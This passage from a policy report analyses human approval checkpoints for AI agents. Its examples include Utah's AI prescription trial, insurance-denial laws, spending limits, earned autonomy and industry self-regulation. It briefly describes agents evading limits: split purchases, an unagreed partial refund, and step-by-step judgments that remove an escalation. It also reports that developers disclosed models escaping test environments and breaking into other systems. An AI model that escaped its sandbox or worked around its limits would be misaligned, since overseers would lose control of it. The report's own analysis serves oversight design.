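The 91% figure is the better guide to how often a doctor would have stopped a renewal. The second doctors saw only cases in which the first had objected, so their reviews could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. They overruled about two-thirds of the objections. If doctors differ that much, a second review of the approved cases would probably have produced some new objections.

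All the reviewers worked for Doctronic, which benefits if they agree with its AI. The state has started an independent review. The doctors also judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem that the patient hadn't mentioned and the pharmacy database didn't show. In a stronger test, independent doctors would interview some of the same patients and read their full records without knowing what the AI had recommended.

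Phase one was also small, designed for only 250 patients. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. But even if 250 patients finished the phase without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about one in 80 (the upper 95% confidence limit). And because a doctor approved every renewal first, the record can't show what would happen without the doctor. The office also said it did not yet have strong evidence of benefits, and that outside testers had found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit.

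Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could use the overly cautious decisions to "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would spare patients unnecessary waits for a doctor and save the company money on doctors' time. However, the system could also approve more renewals that a doctor would have stopped. The results from the first five months would not describe the adjusted system, so the state would need to test it again before reducing review.

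### The licensing board's call for suspension

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial immediately. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* reports that they wrote that people with medical backgrounds should review all such proposals in advance. The board's head, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues had learned of the program from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

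The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They saw no need to suspend the trial because it was still in phase one, with a doctor reviewing every renewal. They promised to share data with the board, and the two sides have since set up a joint working group.

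The reply is convincing about phase one. But the board was worried that the AI would eventually renew prescriptions on its own, and the safeguard officials relied on was due to end after 250 patients. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected to the later phases for a similar reason, arguing that a refill request can be a chance to discover that a patient's condition has worsened or that a drug is causing harm. Reviewing every renewal soon afterwards, as in phase two, can still catch many such cases, though some patients will already have taken the drug. In phase three, no doctor will look at 90% or more of renewals unless someone raises a concern.

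By July 2026, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but the company expected to move to automatic ones soon.

### Federal law and the October expansion

A state cannot waive federal law, and the agreement leaves Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. Under the FDA's guidance, a system that deals directly with patients and renews their prescriptions without a clinician would seem to be a device. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the agency has signaled it does not plan to intervene. If so, companies have less federal incentive to keep a clinician than the guidance suggests, because they can remove the clinician without first persuading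 the FDA to allow it.

In October 2026, news outlets reported that Utah had approved three more trials. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that all three could eventually run without human review. August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercise programs for women. Nolla Health's AI will go further than Doctronic's by issuing first prescriptions, starting with acne creams. These trials expanded the state's program but did not change the scope of Doctronic's own trial.

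Nolla's plan also has three stages. According to the company's public description, two doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, a doctor reviews every case afterwards, for up to 500 patients. In the third, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one doctor in the first stage. To advance, Nolla must meet targets that include 95% agreement with doctors, no serious side effects and written approval from the state, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

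These targets are clearer than Doctronic's but still open to interpretation. Doctronic, for example, would have failed a 95% test if the state counted only the first doctor's opinion and passed if it counted either doctor's. Nolla's sample is also too small to rule out rare harms, although a cream for mild acne is less dangerous than many of the drugs on Doctronic's list.

Nolla's app analyzes scans of the patient's face. The FDA treats any image that software analyzes for a medical purpose as a medical image, so the app appears to fail the first criterion even while doctors approve every prescription. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the trial raises the question of whether Nolla needed the FDA's permission before starting it.

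### Reserving insurance denials for a clinician

Insurers use software to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and so whether to pay for it. As with the online shop's refunds, a wrong refusal saves the company money at someone else's expense, so insurers have less reason to check refusals than approvals.

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the relevant field, may make that determination. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still use AI to sort or approve requests, so the law requires human review only where a mistake would deprive a patient of care.

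Other states followed in 2025 with different wording. Texas forbids automated systems to make a denial "wholly or partly". Nebraska does not allow an algorithm to be the "sole basis" for one. An insurer might try to satisfy that rule by having a doctor sign whatever the software recommends. Maryland's law resembles California's. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's wording comes closest to describing a real review, but an inspector would struggle to verify that one took place.

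None of these laws sets a minimum review time. California sets maximum times, generally five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one. An insurer short of reviewers can meet those deadlines by shortening each review.

The news organization ProPublica reported in 2023 that, before these laws, doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed off on the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said the system helped it pay doctors faster for routine procedures.

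Reviewing 300,000 claims takes doctors 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 15,000 hours at three minutes each. At $150 an hour, the longer reviews would cost more than $2 million. An insurer that reads its claims would struggle to compete on cost with one that does not, unless regulators can tell the difference. SB 1120 should rule out batch approval, because a doctor cannot consider a patient's history in about a second, but it is much less clear whether 30 seconds would be enough.

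No prominent enforcement case has yet shown how short a review regulators in California or Texas would accept. California's regulators can inspect insurers' AI tools and penalize violations, and the Texas insurance commissioner can audit automated systems at any time. Patients sued Cigna over its older system, and in 2025 a federal judge let part of their case proceed.

The state laws also generally do not apply to health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical claims itself. These plans cover more than half of Americans with job-based insurance. Medicare's private plans follow federal rules instead, which also require a suitable health professional to review a denial based on medical necessity.

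Review logs that would help regulators of AI agents would also make hurried denials easier to detect. It would be hard to defend a reviewer whose log recorded two seconds per case and no disagreements with the software.

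## Matching checkpoints to the stakes and reversibility of an action

A law or company policy can require human approval only for actions where a mistake would do serious and lasting damage. An online shop's AI agent could then send small refunds by itself but would need an employee's approval to transfer $50,000. The American train crew rule similarly sets stricter terms for hazardous cargo. Since most actions go ahead without review, such a rule costs a firm less to obey, and a rival gains less by breaking it. But the savings depend on sorting actions correctly, and firms have reasons to exempt too many actions and to drop the remaining checkpoints early.

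### When approval is worth its cost

Approval is worth requiring when the average loss that a review prevents is greater than c, the cost of review and delay. That average loss is p × d × L, where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the chance that a reviewer catches the mistake, and L is the irreversible loss from the mistake.

Suppose the shop's agent is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer catches half of its mistakes, and each review costs $2, made up of $1.50 in wages and 50 cents for the delay. Reviewing a $40 refund prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × $40 = $0.40, which is less than the review costs. Reviewing a $50,000 transfer prevents an average loss of $500, so the review is worthwhile. A review breaks even for a $200 action. If reviewers sometimes reject correct actions, the cost of those rejections should also be included in c, the cost of a review.

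Reversibility matters as much as size. If the shop could always recover all but $100 of a mistaken $50,000 transfer, a review would prevent an average loss of only $1. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of action mainly by how easily someone can undo them. Drafting an email is fully reversible, blocking a card partly reversible, and wiring money irreversible. A delay can make an action easier to reverse. If the bank holds each transfer for 24 hours, an employee can check it after the agent sends it and still stop the money.

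A firm that makes this calculation will probably count only its own losses. If a mistake would cost the firm $100 and its customers $900, a review prevents an average loss of $10, but only $1 of that would fall on the firm, so a $2 review looks wasteful to it. Competition can also raise c, because a customer who has to wait may go to a faster rival. Regulators can correct for both by setting a threshold that reflects everyone's losses and applies to every competitor.

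Approval may not be enough to guard against the largest losses. If a mistake would cost $10 million, the same reviewer would cut the expected loss per action from $200,000 to $100,000, which is still far too high. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that where harm is irreversible, review cannot substitute for prevention, which here means removing the agent's ability to take the action.

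Estimating p and d is difficult, so developers often use simpler tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a rule that an agent asks a person when its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. An inspector can check the last two conditions fairly easily. But the guide counts sending an email as irreversible, so an agent that sends hundreds of routine emails would need hundreds of approvals.

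### Small actions that add up

With a $200 threshold, 1,250 refunds of $40 pay out the same $50,000 without triggering a checkpoint. This is acceptable if the agent's mistakes are unrelated, since reviewing every refund would cost $2,500 and prevent an average of $500 in losses. But the mistakes may share a cause. If a fraudster discovers a message that always gets the agent to pay, all 1,250 refunds could be wrong, and an employee who noticed the pattern early could save most of the money.

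A cumulative limit creates a checkpoint when small actions add up to a large one. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 on each purchase and $250 a day without approval. Three purchases of $90 each pass the $100 check but add up to $270. Software that checks each purchase separately will miss the violation however accurate it is, so it has to keep a running total. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends the same pair of limits for agents that issue refunds or adjust credit limits.

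An agent can still exceed a limit on its running total. Suppose the purchasing agent has a $250 limit, has spent $200, and submits two $40 purchases at the same moment. Both are approved because each is checked separately against the remaining $50, and the total reaches $280. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, prevents this by reserving the money for one request before considering the next. The total could also exceed the limit if an agent divides a job among helper agents that each have a separate limit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes limits for the whole session, including one on irreversible effects. The surrounding software keeps count, the agent cannot change the limits, and a helper never receives a higher limit than the agent that called it.

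A limit also does not make an agent ask for help. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a customer service agent with a $500 limit was asked for an immediate $1,200 refund. The platform could block the full amount, but the agent could still send $500 that the customer had not agreed to accept instead. The researchers counted that as a failure. Preventing it would require another condition, such as a manager's authorization or a record of the customer's consent.

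Steps that are each reversible can have an irreversible result together. A company can restore a deleted database from its backups, and it can replace deleted backups by copying the database. If an agent deletes both, the data is gone. *POLAR* (2026) therefore works backward through an agent's whole sequence of actions to check whether someone could undo it, and adds up what would be lost. A step that someone can compensate for but not undo gets partial credit, and a step with effects outside the system gets none. The method needs an accurate description of what each tool does, which somebody has to write and keep up to date.

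### Who classifies the actions

A firm that saves money by avoiding checkpoints has a reason to classify its agent's actions as low-risk. The agent's work can also change the classification, even if nobody intends it. In another example from Kurady and colleagues, an insurer requires escalation of any application with three or more material problems. An AI system finds four. One step then corrects a mismatched address, another removes a past loss as a duplicate, and a third dismisses a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. The last step counts one problem and does not escalate. Each judgment may be reasonable, but together they remove the need for escalation, which no step had the authority to do.

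Timing can have the same effect. An insurer might require a manager to review applicants with more than $250,000 in past losses. The system finds $210,000 in losses and passes the application without that review, but a late document then adds $75,000. For both problems, Kurady and colleagues propose recalculating the figure from the original evidence before the decision becomes final. They constructed these examples, so it is unclear how often such failures happen in practice.

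Classifying actions by the type of permission they need leaves less room for judgment. The Chinese technology company Tencent does this in its coding agent CodeBuddy, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency. By default, CodeBuddy can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, run commands or contact a website. An agent cannot avoid the checkpoint by describing an edit as harmless, because the type of permission alone determines whether approval is needed.

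Permission types are broad, so one type might cover both a command that lists the files in a folder and one that erases them. CodeBuddy lets users approve a command permanently but prompts them again if a later version looks suspicious, which again requires a judgment about risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a tradeoff in which categories that are too coarse block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain.

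### How extra approvals weaken important ones

Reviewers catch a smaller share of mistakes as they handle more approvals. Suppose an employee at a shop reviews ten $50,000 transfers a day and catches half of the mistakes, which prevents an average of $5,000 in losses a day. The shop then adds 150 refunds of $40 to the employee's daily reviews, and the catch rate drops from 50% to 40% for both transfers and refunds. Reviewing the refunds prevents $48 in losses a day, but the lower catch rate adds $1,000 in losses on the transfers. A rule that requires more approvals can therefore make the shop less safe, even before counting the $300 a day that the extra reviews cost.

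The obvious remedy is to remove low-value approvals, which is the purpose of the threshold. IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take. Reviewers who reject few proposals are not necessarily inattentive, so an employer can also plant wrong proposals and count how many they catch. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) holds regulated firms responsible for preventing rubber-stamping through staff training and internal procedures.

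### Tiers in Singapore, China and the EU

Singapore has the most detailed government guidance on which actions need approval. In its framework, IMDA advises organizations to put checkpoints before actions that are high-stakes, irreversible, or unusual, and before any others the user chooses, such as purchases above a certain amount. If no reviewer is reachable, the system should refuse the action by default. The framework is voluntary, so it does not stop a company's rivals from using fewer checkpoints.

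One of IMDA's case studies comes from Dayos, a business software company that replaced its internal IT help desk software with an AI agent. Dayos scored each type of request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether someone could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, subject to regular audits of a sample |
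| 30% | Correcting data mappings, diagnosing failed connections | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Dayos says it saves $121,000 a year in software licenses, but it gives no error rates. Its tiers also show how hard it is to classify actions. The company treats password resets as fully reversible, yet an impostor who obtains a new password could copy confidential files before anyone cancels it. It puts access requests in the lowest tier and permission changes in the highest, although granting access often means changing someone's permissions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* classifies all permission changes as irreversible.

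Three Chinese government agencies issued guidelines on AI agents on May 8, 2026, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reported. A translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* distinguishes three tiers: decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorization, and decisions that the agent may make alone. The guidelines do not assign payments, deletions or any other action to a tier, so for now companies have to do this themselves. Regulators subject agents in sensitive industries to measures such as registration, testing and product recalls, but rely largely on self-assessment and industry rules for office and entertainment agents.

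The EU AI Act's tiers follow a system's intended use, so they do not separate an agent's small refunds from its large transfers.

### Limits on automated trading

Some actions have to happen faster than a person can review them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that a company must then either automate them without approving each one or not automate them. Stock trading became too fast for people to review each trade long before AI agents, and regulators responded by requiring automatic limits.

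In 2010 the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule requiring brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits or look like errors before those orders reach an exchange. Since 2018 the EU has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch, which cancels all their outstanding orders at once. Because every broker in the market must have these controls, none can legally gain speed by leaving them out.

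The SEC's rule has a mixed record. It was already in force in August 2012, when faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight had a $2 million position limit but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Its systems had also sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

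In 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader canceled the order. The trader had been able to dismiss a pop-up alert without reading all the warnings in it. British regulators fined the bank about £62 million.

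In both cases the warnings failed, and the only control that stopped a large loss did not need a person's attention. This favors hard limits over approval prompts for fast agents. But we cannot tell from two accidents how many others the limits have prevented, and a limit on order size does not stop a mistaken order of ordinary size.

### How many clean cases an agent needs

Many companies plan to relax approvals once an agent has performed well, an approach often called earned autonomy. Utah, for example, plans to reduce doctors' review of AI prescription renewals in phases. But a short trial may not reveal rare errors.

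If an agent's true error rate is r, it has a (1 − r)ⁿ chance of handling n cases without an error. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n clean cases, which is approximately 3/n when n is large. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies this reasoning to a rule that relaxes review after ten clean approvals. Ten clean cases cannot rule out an error rate as high as 26%.

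The threshold rule shows how low the error rate has to be. Approval stops being worthwhile when p falls below c/(dL), so an agent needs about 3dL/c clean cases to show that it no longer needs a checkpoint. With a $2 review that catches half of mistakes, the numbers are:

| Loss from a mistake | Error rate at which approval stops paying | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
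| $5,000 | 1 in 1,250 | 3,750 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 12,500 | 37,500 |

The actions that most need a checkpoint are often too rare for an agent to earn the checkpoint's removal. A shop that makes 20 transfers a month, each of $50,000, would need 156 years to collect 37,500 cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) accepts that for some actions, an agent cannot earn more autonomy through its record on them, even if every outcome has been clean. It also keeps a separate record for each class of action, so a thousand good refunds don't count as evidence about transfers.

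These numbers assume that every case recorded as clean was correct. But during a trial, a "clean" case is usually one that a reviewer approved, so a careless reviewer makes the agent look better. Suppose an agent is wrong 2% of the time. If the reviewer catches half of its mistakes, the agent has a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a rejection. If the reviewer is tired and catches only a tenth, the chance rises to 55%. A company could therefore end oversight because of a clean record that resulted from poor reviewing. Independently checking a sample of cases would give better evidence. The company should also count the cases that reviewers correct before approving, since an agent whose every database query needs a correction can still have a 100% approval rate.

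Some schemes measure experience in time instead of cases. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, recommends at least three, five and eight work cycles before successive increases in autonomy, along with a low error rate and no critical errors. If a team handles 20 cases per cycle, even eight cycles without an error leave an upper limit of about 2% on the error rate. But one critical error is enough to reduce autonomy, and any team member can trigger the reduction without formal approval.

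*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests raising limits in stages, which keeps losses small while evidence accumulates. The shop might raise its limit for unreviewed refunds from $200 to $400 after 300 clean cases, and to $800 after 600. Evidence from a test environment would not be enough, because it applies only to that environment. Evidence from a lower limit may likewise not apply to a higher one, since larger refunds may attract more skilled fraudsters.

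### Why competitors relax review early

Reviewing 37,500 transfers at $2 each costs $75,000, while a rival that stops reviewing after ten pays $20. The rival's decision may look safe for a long time. If its agent makes an average of one mistake per 1,000 transfers, it has about an even chance of handling the next 690 without one. Meanwhile, the rival has lower costs and faster service, and its competitors see no harm to discourage them from copying it.

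Model updates add to the disadvantage of waiting for evidence before removing checkpoints, because a careful firm starts collecting evidence again after each significant update. A firm that updates every three months would have to collect all its evidence in that time or keep its checkpoints permanently. Less careful rivals can install each new model and trust it as much as they trusted the old one.

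A legal minimum number of cases for each class of action would make every competitor bear this burden. Firms that use the same agent could also share their records. A hundred shops that each make 20 transfers a month would collect 37,500 cases in about 19 months, but only if they used the same tools and limits and didn't change the model. Few firms would accept an outdated model for that long. For rare, high-stakes actions, a permanent checkpoint or a hard limit is more realistic than a trial, which competitors could race to finish early.

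## Industry bodies and technical standards

Competitors can also set a minimum level of supervision themselves and enforce it through a self-regulatory organization. This industry-run body writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government regulator. In the strongest version, companies must join to do business. The organization inspects its members and fines, suspends or expels those that break its rules, and a government agency approves the rules and hears appeals.

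### FINRA and the supervision of brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that oversees about 3,200 American brokerage firms. Congress authorized such bodies in 1938, and federal law now requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought it probably unconstitutional for a private body to put a company out of business without government review.

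FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to keep its staff within the law. The firm must write down its procedures and assign every broker to a qualified supervisor. A registered principal, a manager who has passed a licensing exam, must review the firm's transactions and record the review in writing. The firm may decide which trades to examine closely based on their risk. FINRA can fine or suspend supervisors who neglect the job, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. People who approve an AI agent's payments usually lack that incentive.

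FINRA has already punished a firm for letting software replace most of this review. The trading app Robinhood used programs it called "option account approval bots" to decide which customers could trade options, which can be very risky, and principals did little to oversee the bots. The bots approved customers under 21 who claimed more than three years of experience with options. In 2021 FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million for this and other failures, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. The fine was the largest FINRA had imposed and equaled about 6% of Robinhood's 2020 revenue. Even so, FINRA fined two Robinhood companies another $26 million in 2025, again partly for poor supervision.

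FINRA has also missed much larger frauds. Bernard Madoff ran a member firm for decades and had held senior posts at FINRA's predecessor. An internal review in 2009 found that at least five sources had warned staff between 2003 and 2005 about Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors billions. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found work at another firm within a year. Some firms evidently compete by hiring advisers dismissed by stricter rivals.

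In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct a decision. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a "human in the loop", log what agents do and restrict their actions. These suggestions create no new duties, but FINRA had reminded firms in 2024 that its existing rules apply whatever technology they use. It could therefore punish a broker for failing to supervise a trading agent, even though Rule 3110, its supervision rule, doesn't mention such agents. Brokers thus already face a binding minimum, although it doesn't set a number of checkpoints or reviewers.

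### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

American nuclear plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team of roughly 20 people spends two weeks at each plant watching operators and maintenance crews. Some of the inspectors work at other plants, so they know which shortcuts to look for. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. The public does not see the ratings, but the chief executives learn each other's ratings at a private annual meeting.

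A poor rating also costs a plant money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the plant owners control, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A plant that saves money by supervising less may therefore lose part of the saving to higher premiums.

Nuclear plant owners inspect one another because an accident at one plant would hurt them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, every owner faced public hostility and expensive new rules. Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, with a limit of more than $150 million per reactor.

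Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO, which could not close the plant, criticized it for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, shut the plant down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter about its management, and the company's top two executives soon left.

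The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by 2000. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, and there were no uninspected plants for comparison. Both organizations missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had corroded a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's steel lid.

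INPO began with an advantage that an AI body would lack. In 1979 most plants belonged to regulated monopolies, so an owner that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a cheaper rival. Many states later opened their electricity markets to competition, and companies that competed on price bought nearly half of the country's reactors. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) found no evidence that safety worsened at these reactors, and some measures improved. Competition therefore does not always erode safety. But reactor owners have a strong reason to prevent trouble, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, and a shop has no such reason to stop its agent from wrongly refusing refunds.

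### Responsible Care, a program without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. Companies had to adopt the codes to remain members, but they reported on their own progress and outsiders did not inspect them. The association was not known to have expelled a member for poor performance.

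King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program worked by tracking the toxic emissions that about 3,600 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and after joining they improved more slowly than nonmembers. They concluded that companies could use membership to improve their image without doing what the program required.

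Since companies chose whether to join the program, members' pollution might have followed a worse trend even if they hadn't joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which covers 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program.

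In a companion study of industrial accidents, however, the same two economists estimated that membership cut accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. Both estimates depend on how well the researchers separated the effect of joining from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. If both are right, a likely explanation is that members followed the codes where doing so also protected themselves. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbors. The association later began to require outside certification.

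### When an industry can police itself

Extending the two-shop game shows when an industry will police itself. Suppose one shop's agent leaks customers' card details, and the scandal scares people away from all online shops, costing the industry $6 million. A shop that stops supervising its agent earns an extra $4,000 a month but raises the monthly chance of such a scandal by one percentage point. This adds $60,000 a month in expected damage, shared equally among the shops.

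With six shops, each bears $10,000 of the expected damage, so a shop that cuts supervision loses more than it gains, and its rivals have good reason to pay for inspections. With 3,000 shops, each bears $20, so each will cut supervision and hope the others don't. The loss and the gain are equal at 15 shops.

A larger industry needs penalties, which work only if inspectors can see how members behave and members cannot easily quit to avoid them. If membership is voluntary and brings a shop $1,000 a month in extra business, the organization cannot collect a $5,000 monthly fine, because the shop would quit. The state can solve this by making membership compulsory, as it does for brokers, or by threatening stricter rules if the industry fails to regulate itself.

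| | Few members | Visible conduct | Shared damage | Credible state threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | No | Partly, through required records | Weak | Strong |
| INPO | Yes | Yes, through long inspections | Strong | Strong |
| Responsible Care, to 2001 | No, well over 100 | Emissions yes, safety practices mostly no | Strong after Bhopal | Moderate |
| Leading AI developers | Yes | Mostly no | Fairly strong | Weak at the federal level |
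| Businesses that use agents | No | Mostly no | Weak | Depends on the industry |

Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and one company's accident can damage the others. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had escaped test environments or broken into other organizations' systems, and the alarm affected the whole industry. But outsiders cannot see how closely a developer watches its agents. The prospect of shared damage also deters a developer less if it expects to gain a lasting lead by taking the risk.

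The threat of federal regulation was weak when the developers made their latest promises. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that President Trump continued to oppose federal legislation and that Congress was deadlocked. The Deccan Chronicle reported that a new White House task force would prevent "overregulation" (*White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). States were still passing AI laws, but Duball notes that these mostly covered narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions.

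Businesses that use AI agents meet almost none of the conditions for effective self-regulation. There are far too many of them, and few customers would blame one shop for a mistake made by another shop's refund agent. A new body for all of these businesses would probably resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. Existing bodies with compulsory membership, such as FINRA, are better placed to supervise agents in their own industries.

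### Licensed private regulators

Some proposals would let private regulators compete with one another under a government license. Under the plan in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), the government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private companies to achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules and check that its client follows them. The government would check the regulators and could revoke their licenses. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Hadfield argue that private regulators could attract more technical talent and change their rules faster than a government agency.

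California's SB 813, a 2025 bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed voluntary certification of AI models and applications. The state attorney general would have licensed "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify them. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, its developer would have had a defense in court. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that year. Fathom, a nonprofit that backed it, has continued to promote the approach under the name "independent verification organizations".

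A developer that can choose its regulator may pick the most lenient one, which could lead regulators to lower their standards to attract developers. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this danger is real but that better rules can reduce it. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how the researchers and the state's environmental regulator changed this system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. For these factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than auditors under the old system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions.

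Private regulators' incentives also depend on how the government pays them. *Both Eyes Open*, a 2023 paper by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, models a market of AI regulators. Paying them only when they catch unsafe behavior can fail, because once companies behave well, the regulators earn nothing and stop investing in better tests. The paper recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money if they miss something they should have caught. For AI agents, the government could test this by planting wrong refunds in a shop's records and checking whether the private regulator notices that human reviewers approved them.

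Certification under SB 813 would also not have ensured that people supervised a product properly once it was in use. A private regulator might certify that a hiring agent has a working approval screen, while an employer using the agent gives its recruiters five seconds to review each applicant. To keep employers from competing by cutting review time, the regulator would need access to their review logs as well as the developer's tests.

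### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The two-page document describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

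- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some with a government task force on December 3. (The White House now lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, as the sixth company.) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have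 the board committee meet. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

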